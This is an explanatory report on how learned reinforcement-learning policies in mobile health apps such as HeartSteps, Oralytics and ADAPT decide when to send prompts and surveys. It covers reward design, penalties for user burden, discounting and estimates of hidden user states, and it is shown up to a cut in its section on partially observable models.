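# Safety of Learned Policies That Time Health Prompts and User Surveys

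## How a learned policy decides when to prompt and when to ask

Mobile health, or mHealth, is health support delivered through phones and wearable devices. Much of it consists of prompts, which are short messages meant to change behaviour, such as a suggestion to walk, a reminder to brush your teeth or a tip for getting through an evening without cannabis. Timing matters because a suggestion to walk is useless during a meeting and mildly annoying just after a run. Researchers therefore build just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs), which use a person's changing situation to decide whether, when and how to offer support. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes the hard part as finding moments when a person needs support and is also free to act on it.

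Many JITAIs follow rules that experts wrote beforehand. For example, a rule using a threshold from the walking app HeartSteps might suggest getting up if the wristband has counted fewer than 150 steps in the last 40 minutes. D3C's *Advancing mHealth with artificial intelligence*, a page from a University of Michigan research centre, contrasts these fixed rules with personalized JITAIs, whose rules change as users' data come in. The usual method is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm tries actions, records what follows and increasingly chooses the actions that scored well. Evidence for JITAIs in general is still limited. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a 2026 review of 37 studies with 6,939 participants, found promising but uneven effects, and most of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

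### A day with two decision points

Nadia is an invented office worker whose app may send her a walking prompt at 12:30 and again at 18:00. These two times are her decision points. Her numbers are also made up, but the algorithm is a simplified copy of the one that *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes for the second version of HeartSteps, which had five decision points a day.

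At 12:30 the software receives data showing that Nadia is at work, has taken 240 steps in the last half hour, and opened the app twice yesterday. It uses these data to form the **state**, the set of numbers that describes her situation at that moment. One of these numbers is a running "dosage" of recent prompts. At each decision point, the software multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the previous decision point. Nadia's dosage is now 4.0.

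An **action** is something the software can do, which here means sending a prompt or staying silent. The **policy** is the rule that turns the state into an action or, as in HeartSteps, into a probability of each action. The policy does this in three steps.

1. The software holds an estimate of how much a prompt would raise Nadia's walking in this state, together with its uncertainty. Picture a bell curve with its centre at 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20. (The scale is logarithmic, so 0.10 means roughly a tenth more steps.)
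2. It sets a hurdle that stands for the later cost of wearing her out. At a dosage of 4.0 the hurdle is 0.05.
3. It computes how much of the bell curve lies above the hurdle. With μ for the centre, σ for the standard deviation, η for the hurdle and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of prompting is Φ((μ − η)/σ) = Φ(0.25), or about 0.60.

The software then makes a random draw with those odds. It comes up "send", and the phone buzzes.

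This procedure is Thompson sampling. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines its basic form as picking each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. The algorithm tries both actions often while the estimate is vague, then picks one more often as the estimate becomes more precise. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a balance between performing well now (exploitation) and gathering information that may improve performance later (exploration).

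Nadia walks 900 steps in the next half hour. The **reward**, the number the algorithm is designed to maximize over time, is the logarithm of that count, about 6.8. The half-hour step count is a proximal outcome, a short-term result that designers hope will lead to the distal outcome, better health. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that whether it does is a separate question.

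By 18:00 Nadia is at home and her dosage has risen to 0.95 × 4.0 + 1 = 4.8. The estimated effect of a prompt at home is only 0.02, and the hurdle has risen to 0.08. The probability of a prompt drops to Φ(−0.3), about 0.38, and this time the random draw results in no prompt. She still walks 1,100 steps because the dog needs to go out. This evening is as useful to the algorithm as the lunch hour, because the effect of prompts can be estimated only by comparing prompted and unprompted moments in similar states. The 900 steps after the lunchtime prompt don't by themselves show that it worked, since Nadia might have walked to the sandwich shop anyway.

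Overnight the software refits its estimates with the day's two results, which hardly change them. Suppose Nadia's half-hour counts scatter around their predicted values with a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale. The precision of the estimate (one divided by its variance) starts at 25, and a decision point with a prompt probability of 0.6 adds on average 0.6 × 0.4 / 2² = 0.06. Halving the variance therefore takes about 417 decision points, or nearly seven months. This is why Liao and colleagues set the first estimates from an earlier trial of the same app.

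### Acting for now, planning ahead and learning in use

If the hurdle were zero, Nadia's algorithm would be a **contextual bandit**, which picks actions for their immediate reward in the current situation. It would prompt her with probability 0.69 at lunch and 0.54 in the evening, instead of 0.60 and 0.38. The probabilities differ because a bandit ignores a prompt's later effects, while Nadia's algorithm takes them into account. Prompts tend to help a little now and do some harm later, so a bandit is likely to send too many.

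An algorithm that plans ahead also accounts for how an action affects future states. How far ahead it looks depends on the **discount factor**, γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is two steps for a γ of 0.5 and ten steps for 0.9. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses weekly steps and a γ of 0.9 for ADAPT, a trial that aims to improve how heart patients feel about exercise.

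An algorithm that tries to maximize long-run totals learns slowly, because those totals are noisy and one person supplies only a few hundred data points. HeartSteps compromises by assuming that a prompt affects the future only through the dosage, which makes the prompt's later negative effects easy to estimate, but only crudely. In the pilot data, one keen participant's response to prompts began to fade around 10 July, but the probability of prompting did not really start to fall until 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the method for estimating these later effects needed improvement.

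A team can fit a policy to old data and freeze it before release, so that every later user gets the same rule. In **online learning**, the software keeps updating the policy while people use it. Gazi and colleagues argue for updating because new users differ from past ones and because phones, habits and treatments change within a few years. However, updating means that the policy in month three is not quite the one anyone inspected before launch. Designers must also decide whose data to use. In HeartSteps, the software learned separately for each participant, which is slow. Pooling everyone's data is faster but pulls each user's policy towards the average person.

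### Micro-randomization

The random draw at each decision point also has a scientific use. An ordinary trial randomly assigns each participant once, to treatment or control, while a **micro-randomized trial** (MRT) randomizes the same participant again at every decision point. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs, gives an example with people trying not to smoke. Participants report on their phones how strong their urge is. If the person is driving, nothing more happens. Otherwise the software sends a prompt with probability 0.5, and the researchers check whether the person lapses in the next three hours.

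The first HeartSteps trial randomized each of its 37 adults up to 210 times, at five decision points a day for 42 days, with a 0.3 probability of a walking suggestion each time. Because chance alone determined which moments got a prompt, a difference in steps between prompted and unprompted moments can be attributed to the prompt. Analysts can also test whether the effect is larger at home than at work, or in week one than in week six.

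Thompson sampling can be used in a micro-randomized trial (MRT) because it also chooses at random whether to send a prompt. The probability of a prompt changes from moment to moment, so the software has to record it each time for analysts to correct for it, and it may never reach 0 or 1. HeartSteps kept it between 0.1 and 0.8. An MRT directly measures the short-term effect of individual prompts, and other study designs are needed to find out whether a person is healthier after a year.

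### Prompts and queries

Nadia's motivation is a latent state, meaning that it matters to the decision but doesn't show up in her step count or any other sensor data. The software can only assign probabilities to its possible values, and this set of probabilities is called a belief. Decision problems of this type are called partially observable. To learn more, the software can send a **query**, a survey question such as "How committed do you feel to being active today?"

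Queries and prompts do different jobs, though they may look identical on a lock screen. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the prompt a control action and the query a measurement action. In its model, the software first chooses whether to ask and then, with or without an answer, whether to prompt. The query brings no reward of its own, but it lets the software choose the next prompt knowing the true state and improves its estimates for later days. Prompts and queries both cause burden, meaning effort and annoyance for the user. In the model, a query can make future states worse, for instance by leaving the user less engaged.

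In practice, prompting and asking can overlap. HeartSteps delivered its morning motivational message as part of the morning survey, so a single notification served as both. Learned policies that decide when to ask have so far been mostly limited to simulations. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026), for example, runs the ask-then-prompt sequence on 42 simulated HeartSteps users. The systems that real people have used, or soon will, send their surveys on a schedule. ADAPT also randomly picks the long or short form of its weekly questionnaire, but it does so separately from the learned policy.

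### The systems behind the evidence

Besides HeartSteps and ADAPT, which uses the HeartSteps app, the most important systems are Oralytics for toothbrushing, MiWaves for cannabis use, and PEARL for exercise. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes Oralytics and MiWaves. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes PEARL, which ran inside the Fitbit app.

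| System | Users and length | What the policy chooses | Reward | Policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps, version 2 | Adults with stage 1 hypertension, 90 days | Walking suggestion or silence, 5 times a day | Log of steps in the next 30 minutes | Nightly |
| Oralytics | 79 dental patients, 70 days | Brushing prompt or silence, twice a day | A function of brushing time | Weekly |
| MiWaves | 122 cannabis users aged 18–25, 30 days | Behaviour-change message or silence, twice a day | Engagement with the app and its prompts | Daily |
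| PEARL | 13,463 Fitbit users in four groups, 60 days | Theme and time of one daily nudge | Change in 24-hour steps from the user's own baseline | Weekly |
| ADAPT (start planned for fall 2026) | About 75 cardiac rehabilitation patients on the learned policy, 36 weeks | Activity suggestion or silence, twice a day except Sundays | Weekly score for feelings about activity | Weekly |

PEARL is by far the largest trial. Everyone in its three nudge groups got exactly one nudge a day, so its policy, unlike the others, could never choose to send nothing. The trial therefore provides little evidence about when an app should leave people alone. It used epsilon-greedy rather than Thompson sampling. Epsilon-greedy takes the action with the highest predicted reward some of the time and picks one of the twelve actions at random the rest of the time.

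### What can go wrong for the user

The mildest harm is **nuisance**, a prompt that interrupts someone without helping. In the HeartSteps pilot, one participant took an average of 38 fewer steps in the half hour after decision points than in the first, prompt-free week, and the estimated effect of a suggestion fell below zero. Yet the probability of prompting stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, or one or two pointless suggestions on a day when the participant was available at all five decision points. Liao and colleagues thought this was likely too much. Thompson sampling allows such prompts by design, since an estimate half a standard deviation below the hurdle still produces a prompt 31 percent of the time. Step counts do not measure how annoyed the participant was. Oralytics and MiWaves both checked for an unreasonable number of prompts, and Trella and colleagues report that neither trial detected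 this problem.

**Disengagement** is worse, because the app can't help a user who has deleted it. The evidence for it is partial. Habituation, a weakening response to repeated prompts, is well supported. In the first HeartSteps trial, the effect of a suggestion shrank the longer people had been in the study. It is plausible that prompts drive people to quit, and Gazi and colleagues warn that poor delivery can lead users to remove the app, but the PEARL results don't support this. The control group, which received no nudges, had the highest withdrawal rate, at 13.5 percent. Perhaps those people left because they were getting nothing. In any case, one nudge a day is a light load, and the result does not carry over to five.

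The next risk is **withholding support** from someone who needs it. Faults in the software around the policy have already caused this. Early in the Oralytics trial, the server didn't wait for all the prompt schedules and sent some participants blank ones. Staff noticed that very few people had any prompts coming, and the team fixed the fault the next business day. In MiWaves, a mismatch in the list of active users gave one participant the option meant for another. A policy could also withhold support because of what it has learned, though this is a predicted risk rather than an observed one. For example, it could learn during a good month that Nadia does not need prompts, then stop sending them just as she starts to slip.

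A **prompt at a dangerous moment**, especially while the user is driving, is also a harm that has been foreseen but not documented. HeartSteps's designers prevent the policy from sending a prompt when sensors indicate that the user might be driving. This protection depends on how accurately the sensors detect driving.

The most serious possible harm is a **missed sign of crisis**. MiWaves asks young adults about their cannabis and alcohol use twice a day, and in the trial behind *Personalizing digital mental health* participants rate their mood from 1 to 9 three hours after each message. A learning algorithm treats a rating of 1 as a low reward, which makes it more likely to try a different message the next day. If its only actions are "send" and "do not send", it cannot learn to arrange a phone call. The checks that Trella and colleagues describe cover prompt counts, probabilities, data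 transfer and computer memory, all of which can be normal while a user is in serious trouble. This harm, too, is foreseen but not documented. The lack of documented cases is only slightly reassuring, because a system that cannot recognize a crisis would not record having missed one.

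## Choosing a reward that counts burden

Several of these harms can happen without any malfunction. A learning algorithm increases whatever number its designers choose as the reward, so a policy can score well while worsening something that number leaves out. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* warns that a policy can exploit such omissions and still be mathematically optimal. Suppose Nadia's app passes every software check, but its reward counts only her steps in the next half hour. A lunchtime prompt that brings 50 extra steps then counts as a success, even if it also makes her slightly more likely to mute the app next month.

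Designers rarely use health itself as the reward because it changes too slowly to guide twice-daily decisions, so they pick a stand-in. Qian et al., in a guide to micro-randomized trials, give several reasons why improving the stand-in may not improve health. The gain may be too small to matter, the assumed link between the stand-in and health may be wrong, or the person may compensate, for example by walking less at other times of day.

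### Four rewards and what they leave out

The MiWaves reward contains no measure of cannabis use. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines a score from 0 to 3 for each half-day. A participant who ignores the app earns 0. Browsing it for more than ten seconds without finishing the check-in earns 1, and finishing the check-in earns 2, or 3 if the participant also reports having thought about or used an idea from the app's messages. Reported cannabis use is part of the state, so it can influence when the policy sends a message. But the score can be 3 for someone who uses cannabis every day and answers every check-in, and 0 for someone who quits and loses interest in the app. Sending a message may also raise the score simply by giving the participant an idea to report having thought about.

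Ghosh and colleagues state that this design assumes more engagement will lead to less cannabis use. The trial could not test that assumption because, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), every participant received the app, so there was no comparison group.

Still, an engagement reward has the advantage of reflecting disengagement at once, because a participant who gets fed up and stops opening the app scores 0 twice a day. With a step-count reward, the software may treat an unworn wristband as either inactivity or missing data.

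The Oralytics reward is closer to the health outcome. *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines brushing quality as Q = min(B − P, 180), where B is seconds spent brushing and P is seconds spent pressing too hard. The cap of 180 removes any gain from extreme over-brushing. However, dentists recommend 120 seconds, so a policy could gain up to 60 extra points a session by getting people who already brush for two minutes to brush for three. The formula also ignores where people brush, so three gentle minutes on the front teeth score the full 180. These gaps probably matter little for the intended users. In two earlier studies, people averaged 86 and 78 seconds a session and skipped 38 and 48 percent of sessions, which leaves plenty of room for real improvement.

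HeartSteps rewards steps in the next 30 minutes. Qian et al. explain the window as a compromise, because 5 or even 15 minutes would give people too little time to act and an hour would add too much unrelated walking. The obvious weakness is that the window misses compensation, where a prompted walk replaces a later one. If Nadia would have walked to the sandwich shop at 13:15 and a prompt gets her to go at 12:35, the reward rises but her daily total stays the same. PEARL's reward, the change in steps over a whole day, would correctly show no gain here, but it includes far more walking unrelated to the prompt. Because the HeartSteps reward uses a logarithm, going from 100 to 200 steps adds as much reward as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a policy can do well by causing small increases in movement when people are otherwise inactive.

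ADAPT uses the slowest of the four rewards, a weekly 12-item questionnaire about how participants feel about being active. Liu and colleagues chose it because people who feel more positive about activity tend to be more active later, and because more steps this week do not necessarily mean that someone will keep walking next year. But the link between feelings and later activity is an association, so pleasant, undemanding suggestions could raise the score without getting anyone to walk further. The questionnaire also yields much less data, with one score for every twelve decisions. Each participant supplies at most 36 rewards in 36 weeks, compared with up to 450 in 90 days of HeartSteps.

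### Evidence that prompts wear off

As defined so far, none of these measures deducts anything for the prompt itself. Whether that matters depends on how much prompts burden the user, and the best evidence comes from the first HeartSteps trial, which randomized suggestions throughout its six weeks. Over the whole trial, a suggestion raised the step count in the next half hour by an average of 14 percent, or 35 steps on top of 253 (p = 0.06). At the start, the gain was 66 percent, or 167 steps. Suggestions to take a walk raised the count by 107 percent (271 steps) at the start and by 24 percent (59 steps) on average. Suggestions to interrupt sitting with a brief movement had no detectable effect. If the overall effect started at 66 percent, averaged 14 percent and declined linearly on the log scale, it would have reached zero around day 28 of 42.

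Qian et al. report that the designers wanted participants to see two suggestions a day, to limit burden and habituation. In pilot testing, participants missed about one a day because their phone was in a bag or coat pocket, so the designers raised the rate to three a day.

It is less clear why the effect shrank. Everyone received suggestions at the same average rate, so the total each person had received rose with their days in the trial, and the app's novelty may have worn off regardless of how often it sent suggestions. There is some evidence that the suggestions themselves contributed. Liao and colleagues found that a suggestion worked less well after a period with many recent ones, and such periods arose largely by chance. However, they tried several ways of weighting recent against older suggestions, and the link was significant only when older ones kept much of their weight. A cleaner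 test would randomly assign people to receive suggestions at different rates for the whole study.

A master's thesis by Gotzian (2023) offers a more hopeful explanation. Participants' overall steps stayed constant while the effect of a suggestion shrank, so perhaps they had partly internalized the message and were walking more without prompts, which would narrow the difference between prompted and unprompted moments. Gotzian's simulation shows that habituation and internalization together could produce this pattern, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. Fewer prompts would be the right response under either explanation, but the app would have left the user better off only under Gotzian's.

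Other studies broadly agree. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a micro-randomized trial with 93 students, found that texts may increase steps from one day to the next and that the effect falls with time. In the pilot study *A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents (Mobile App for Physical Activity)*, heart rate half an hour after a prompt rose significantly in the second week (p = 0.03) but not in the third (p = 0.46). This is weak evidence of habituation because the analysis covered only 17 adolescents and the p-values match one-sided tests. The first week also showed no significant effect, so there was no strong initial response that could have faded.

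Responding less to prompts is also much less drastic than deleting the app. PEARL suggests that prompts don't drive people to quit, since the group without nudges had the most withdrawals. The closest to direct evidence of burden comes from a trial that randomly sent 16 office workers a request to stand, a request to move, or nothing in each hour of the working day, for up to four weeks. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to the results. In that model, a request tended to lower people's later willingness to respond, more so for moving than for standing, while complying tended to raise it. The estimates were uncertain. Liu and colleagues also describe the signal of burden as weak and sparse in data from an earlier ADAPT trial. Designers who include burden in a reward are therefore relying on theory as well as data.

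### How much a later cost weighs

A prompt's benefit may come within half an hour and its burden weeks later, so the discount factor largely determines whether the burden counts. Liu and colleagues compared weekly discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 for ADAPT. An outcome three weeks ahead has a weight of 0.5³ = 0.125 with the first factor and 0.9³ = 0.729 with the second.

Suppose a week of frequent suggestions raises the current score by 1 point but tires the participant, which lowers the score three weeks later by 3 points. With a weekly discount factor of 0.5, the total is 1 − 3 × 0.5³ = 0.625, so an algorithm would send the suggestions even if its estimate of the burden were exact, and the participant would end up 2 points worse off. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 1 − 3 × 0.9³ = −1.187, so the algorithm would not send them.

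The gap is wider when the burden lasts. If the suggestions instead lowered every score by 0.3 points starting two weeks later, the discounted loss would be 0.3 × γ²/(1 − γ), which is 0.15 when γ is 0.5 and 2.43 when γ is 0.9. Liu and colleagues chose 0.9, which also did better in simulation.

A discount factor means little without its time step, and the same 0.9 can describe a patient algorithm or a hasty one.

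| Setting | Time step | Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of an outcome three weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, rejected option | Week | 0.5 | 2 weeks | 0.125 |
| ADAPT, chosen option | Week | 0.9 | 10 weeks | 0.729 |
| Pulick and colleagues, main experiment | Day | 0.8 | 5 days | 0.009 |
| Pulick and colleagues, longest horizon | Day | 0.98 | 50 days | 0.654 |
| HeartSteps, value selected in simulation | Decision point, 5 a day | 0.9 | 2 days | 0.00002 |

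With the HeartSteps discount factor, an algorithm can withhold a prompt today so that tomorrow's prompt stays effective, but burden that takes three weeks to appear gets almost no weight. A contextual bandit has a discount factor of zero, so its designers have to account for burden in some other way.

### A penalty for sending too often

The Oralytics team brought it in through the reward. Their algorithm is a bandit, and it learns from R = Q − C, where Q is brushing quality and C is a cost that applies only when the software sends a message:

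C = ξ₁ · 1[B̄ > 111] · 1[Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂ · 1[Ā > 0.8]

Each 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. B̄ is the user's average brushing quality over the last 14 brushing times, which make up one week, and Ā is the share of those times with a message. Both averages give more weight to recent brushing times, with each one counting 13/14 as much as the next. The 111-second threshold is the median brushing duration in an earlier study. The penalties ξ₁ and ξ₂ are both 100 in the version that Trella and colleagues planned to use.

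Marcus, an invented participant, averages 125 seconds of brushing and has had messages at about 60 percent of recent brushing times. He would brush for 130 seconds with another message and 124 without it. The message triggers the ξ₁ penalty, so the algorithm records a reward of 30 for sending it and 124 for not sending it, and the probability of sending in such states should fall. If his message share passes 80 percent, both penalties apply, totaling 200. Since Q cannot exceed 180, even a perfect session after a message would score below a skipped session without one. A poor brusher incurs no penalty until the share passes 80 percent, roughly 11 messages a week. Trella and colleagues set the lower threshold for good brushers because they expected this group to be more easily annoyed.

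The penalty stands in for something that a planning algorithm would estimate. Write V* for the best total reward still obtainable from a given state. Sending is worthwhile if the immediate gain exceeds

E[V*(next state) | silence] − E[V*(next state) | message],

which is the future value that the message destroys. An ordinary bandit treats this difference as zero. The cost C replaces the zero with a rough figure chosen by hand, and the algorithm has no extra parameters to learn. The team still judges the resulting policy on brushing quality alone.

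To choose the penalties, Trella and colleagues built simulated users from the brushing records of 13 people in an earlier study. Those people had received no messages, so the team had to invent how the simulated users would respond to messages and how they would habituate. When a simulated user had received too many messages, the effect of later ones shrank to 80 percent, 50 percent or nothing, depending on the version of the simulation. The user recovered after a week if the messages had eased off. The team then tested penalties from 0 to 180 in trials of 72 simulated users, repeating each trial 100 times, and looked at results for the average user and the user at the 25th percentile.

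Setting both penalties to zero, which gives the ordinary bandit, produced the worst result in every version. The best penalties were larger when habituation was stronger. For worse-off users, the best ξ₁ was zero because they rarely brushed well enough to trigger it. The team set both penalties to 100 as a compromise.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the simulated users became habituated at the same thresholds that the penalty uses (111 for B̄, and 0.5 and 0.8 for Ā). The result therefore shows that a penalty helps if it applies when people tire of messages, but not whether real people tire at those thresholds. The simulation also assumed that a message never immediately reduces brushing.

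Such a penalty also contains a value judgement, because someone has to decide how many seconds of brushing offset one excess message. *The Evidence Ladder* recommends making the effect of such weights a primary analysis. If a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, there is a problem with the study's goal, and the best policy has not yet been identified. The review also advises against relying on a large penalty to rule out a dangerous action, since the algorithm can still choose that action if the gain is large enough. Dangerous actions, such as sending a prompt to someone who is driving, need a fixed block instead.

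### Recent prompts as part of the state

HeartSteps leaves the reward unchanged and keeps a running count of prompts, the dosage from Nadia's example. Because the dosage is a state variable, the algorithm can learn that a prompt achieves less at a dosage of 8 than at 2. With this alone, a bandit could still send one more prompt today even if it made tomorrow's prompts less effective. The hurdle in Nadia's example accounts for that later effect.

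Each night the software recalculates the hurdle with a simplified model of her future. The model draws her location, her other circumstances and her availability at random from her past, and assumes that prompts change only the dosage. For each dosage, the hurdle is the difference between the best discounted future reward after a prompt and the best without one. To make the result more stable, the software blends the new estimate with one from the first HeartSteps trial.

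Unlike the Oralytics penalty, the hurdle comes from data, and it can shrink for a user whose response doesn't weaken, although the part taken from the first trial remains. Liao and colleagues tested the method on simulated versions of the 37 people in the first trial, and it earned more reward than an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of them. The average gain was about 30 units of log steps over 450 decision points, or roughly 7 percent more steps in each half hour. The two algorithms also model steps without a prompt differently, which may explain some of the gain.

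The dosage is a crude measure of burden. It counts every prompt sent, including those the user never notices, and a welcome suggestion adds as much as an irritating one. Past prompts also fade from it quickly. With a decay factor of 0.95, a prompt loses half its weight in 13.5 decision points, or 2.7 days. On the first trial's schedule, with a suggestion at 60 percent of decision points, the dosage would level off around 0.6/0.05 = 12 within about two weeks. A decline that continued into weeks four to six would need some other explanation, and a policy that tracks only the dosage could not anticipate it. The method can miss even short-term burden, as its slow reaction to the keen pilot participant whose response was fading shows. Liao and colleagues suggest using richer measures of burden and engagement.

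### An engagement state that prompts can lower

ADAPT's designers adopt that idea by modelling how the user feels about the app. Experts drew a causal diagram in which an activity suggestion affects the weekly score through two paths.

- The **benefit pathway** runs from the suggestion to the steps taken in the next four hours and to how the participant expects activity to feel. These influence the score at the end of the week.
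- The **burden pathway** runs from the suggestion to signs of engagement, namely app page views, wearing the wristband and completing daily surveys. These influence how useful the participant finds the app the following week. Perceived usefulness then affects steps and expected feelings, and through them the score a week after that.

Burden therefore affects the reward a week later than benefit does, and it can carry over from week to week. The reward is still the feelings score, with no deduction per message. A suggestion that annoys someone counts against the policy only if the annoyance eventually makes activity less appealing. Perceived usefulness is a latent state, which the software estimates from the signs of engagement and survey answers. Because data on burden are sparse, Liu and colleagues fix the strength of these links from the earlier trial and do not relearn it for each person.

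Waiting two weeks to find out about burden makes for slow learning, so the team adds an early signal. Writing Y for the estimated feelings score, E for estimated perceived usefulness and w for the week, the algorithm learns from

Y(w+1) + γE(w+1) − E(w).

A suggestion that damages perceived usefulness now lowers the reward in the same week. The extra term is built so that the policy does not learn to pursue perceived usefulness for its own sake. When the weekly terms are discounted and added up over W weeks, the intermediate values cancel, leaving γ^W · E(W) − E(0). The starting value E(0) is the same whatever the policy does, and with γ = 0.9 the final value has a weight of only 0.02 after 36 weeks. The best policy therefore stays almost the same, and exactly the same over an infinite horizon. The Oralytics penalty, by contrast, changes which policy scores best by design.

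The team also splits each weekly score across the week's twelve decisions, using the steps and other signals that followed each one. Otherwise the learning algorithm would have to infer from a single number on Monday which decisions had helped.

Pulick and colleagues go further and let the user's response to a prompt feed back into engagement. Their equation for the engagement state x is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + c·d(t) + noise.

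Here u is 1 if the app makes a recommendation, and d is 1 if the user follows it. The constant a sets how much engagement persists from one day to the next, b is the effect of receiving a recommendation, and c is the effect of following it. The chance that the user follows a recommendation is σ(x + μ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and μ reflects how easy the recommendation is.

In an example with invented values, Nadia has b = −0.4, c = 0.6, μ = −0.5 and a current engagement of 0. She follows a prompt with probability σ(−0.5), or 0.38. If she follows it, her engagement rises to 0.2 on average, and her chance of following the next prompt is 0.43. If she ignores it, her engagement drops to −0.4 on average, and that chance is 0.29. A prompt raises her engagement on average only if she is more than 67 percent likely (0.4/0.6) to follow it, so a message that builds an engaged user's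 habit can wear down a tired user.

This suggests sparing the people least likely to respond, whereas the Oralytics penalty spares people who already brush well. Both could be right, because brushing well is not the same as being receptive to messages, and the Oralytics team worried about annoying people who had little need for messages. No trial has compared the two approaches, but the difference between them shows how much a burden model depends on its designers' beliefs about what annoys people.

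Pulick and colleagues tested planning on 100 synthetic patients generated from the office-worker model. Each day an algorithm could suggest standing, suggest moving, send a motivating message or do nothing. The motivating message earned no reward itself but could raise engagement on later days. The team measured each algorithm's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy, on a scale where random choice scores about 1. Their planning algorithm, UCB-BOLD, learns the equation above for each patient and favours actions that might turn out well while its estimates are still uncertain.

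Over two simulated years, the patients split fairly clearly into two groups. For about 30 to 40 percent, a bandit or even the same suggestion every day did almost as well as the best policy. The others needed a mixture of actions and benefited from planning. Among the half of patients each algorithm served worst, regret averaged 0.13 with UCB-BOLD and 0.40 with the bandit. Among the worst-served 5 percent, it averaged 0.30 and 0.87, so the bandit was hardly better for them than choosing at random. The bandit's disadvantage grew as the discount factor rose and when the team added a penalty for letting engagement fall too low.

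Simpler policies did better in some conditions. When the motivating message had no effect and moving was worth twice as much as standing, the bandit did better for the typical patient, because suggesting movement nearly all the time was right for many people. The conditions also favored UCB-BOLD throughout, since the simulated patients behaved according to the equation it assumed and it received an exact measure of their engagement every day. The office-worker trial did not measure engagement, and a real app would have to ask users about it, which adds to their burden. Pulick and colleagues say they used the trial to generate plausible patients, not to test whether the equation is true.

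### When a simple bandit is enough

The first reason to use a bandit is that data are scarce. Oralytics makes 140 decisions per user, and the outcomes are noisy. A full planning algorithm has to learn how each action changes the user's state as well as the reward, and Trella and colleagues did not expect enough data for that. They pooled all users' data even for the bandit. With so little data, an algorithm that plans only a short way ahead can learn a policy that earns more reward even over the long run, because its estimates vary less.

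Reliability is another argument for bandits, which Trella and colleagues considered more likely to run stably under trial conditions. The algorithm has to finish updating in time to make the day's decisions, with nobody available to fix it if it fails, and researchers cannot freely change it mid-trial without endangering the results.

Pulick and colleagues' results with synthetic patients support this caution more than one might expect. Two of the algorithms they compared could plan ahead but had no equation for engagement and had to learn each action's value by trial and error. In the worst-served half of patients, their regret was 0.37 and 0.38, only slightly lower than the bandit's 0.40. Most of UCB-BOLD's advantage therefore came from planning with a compact model that happened to be correct.

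A bandit can also have too little data. *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* (Baek, Boutilier and colleagues, 2023) studied Keheala, a service in Kenya that asks tuberculosis patients to confirm each day on their phones that they have taken their medication. Staff can call patients who stop confirming, but on an average day eight times as many patients qualified for a call as the staff could reach. In a simulation fitted to Keheala's pilot data, a bandit matched the existing rule's confirmation rate with 23 calls a day instead of 26. When calls were very scarce, the bandit did worse than the rule because it gathered too little data to learn from.

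Baek and colleagues propose an alternative that avoids experimenting on current patients. It uses the pilot data to predict each patient's long-run confirmations under the old rule, with and without a call today, and gives the calls to the patients with the largest predicted difference. In the simulation, it matched the old rule with about half the calls. The method accounts for long-run effects without a full model of behaviour, and it suits services that already have good pilot data. However, the scarce resource here was staff time, not patients' patience. The reward is also a proxy again, since a patient can confirm a dose without swallowing it.

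The choice of reward should depend heavily on how long the policy will be used. MiWaves ran for 30 days and Oralytics for 70, and over such periods a bandit with a sensible penalty for burden probably loses little. ADAPT will run for 36 weeks and aims to build habits that last after it ends, so a policy that ignores slowly accumulating burden could undermine that aim. Its design accounts for longer-term effects but relies on stronger assumptions, including a diagram drawn by experts and links estimated from 28 earlier participants. If those assumptions are wrong, 36 weekly scores per person will correct them only slowly.

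## Estimating user states the system cannot observe

ADAPT's policy depends on two latent states: how participants feel about activity and how useful they find the app. Latent states such as motivation, stress and fatigue can determine whether a prompt helps or harms, and by how much.

The clearest trial evidence comes from *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020). The team randomized 1,565 interns each week for six months to receive notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or none. They estimated that notifications raised mood after a week of low mood and lowered it after a week of high mood. Each extra point of mood in the previous week reduced the effect by 0.052 points (p = 0.001), a small shift but enough to change the effect's sign. Activity notifications showed the same pattern with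 steps, and sleep notifications with sleep. A system designed on the assumption that unhappy people have no patience for messages would therefore have withheld notifications in the weeks when they improved mood.

### From a hidden state to a belief

The interns reported their mood every day in a one-question survey. An app without such reports has to infer the state, and the standard model for this is a **partially observable Markov decision process**. It has states, actions, rewards and a discount factor, as before, plus two sets of probabilities:

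- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s changes to s′ after action a. "Markov" means that this depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.
- O(o | s) is the probability of a signal o, such as an opened app, when the hidden state is s.

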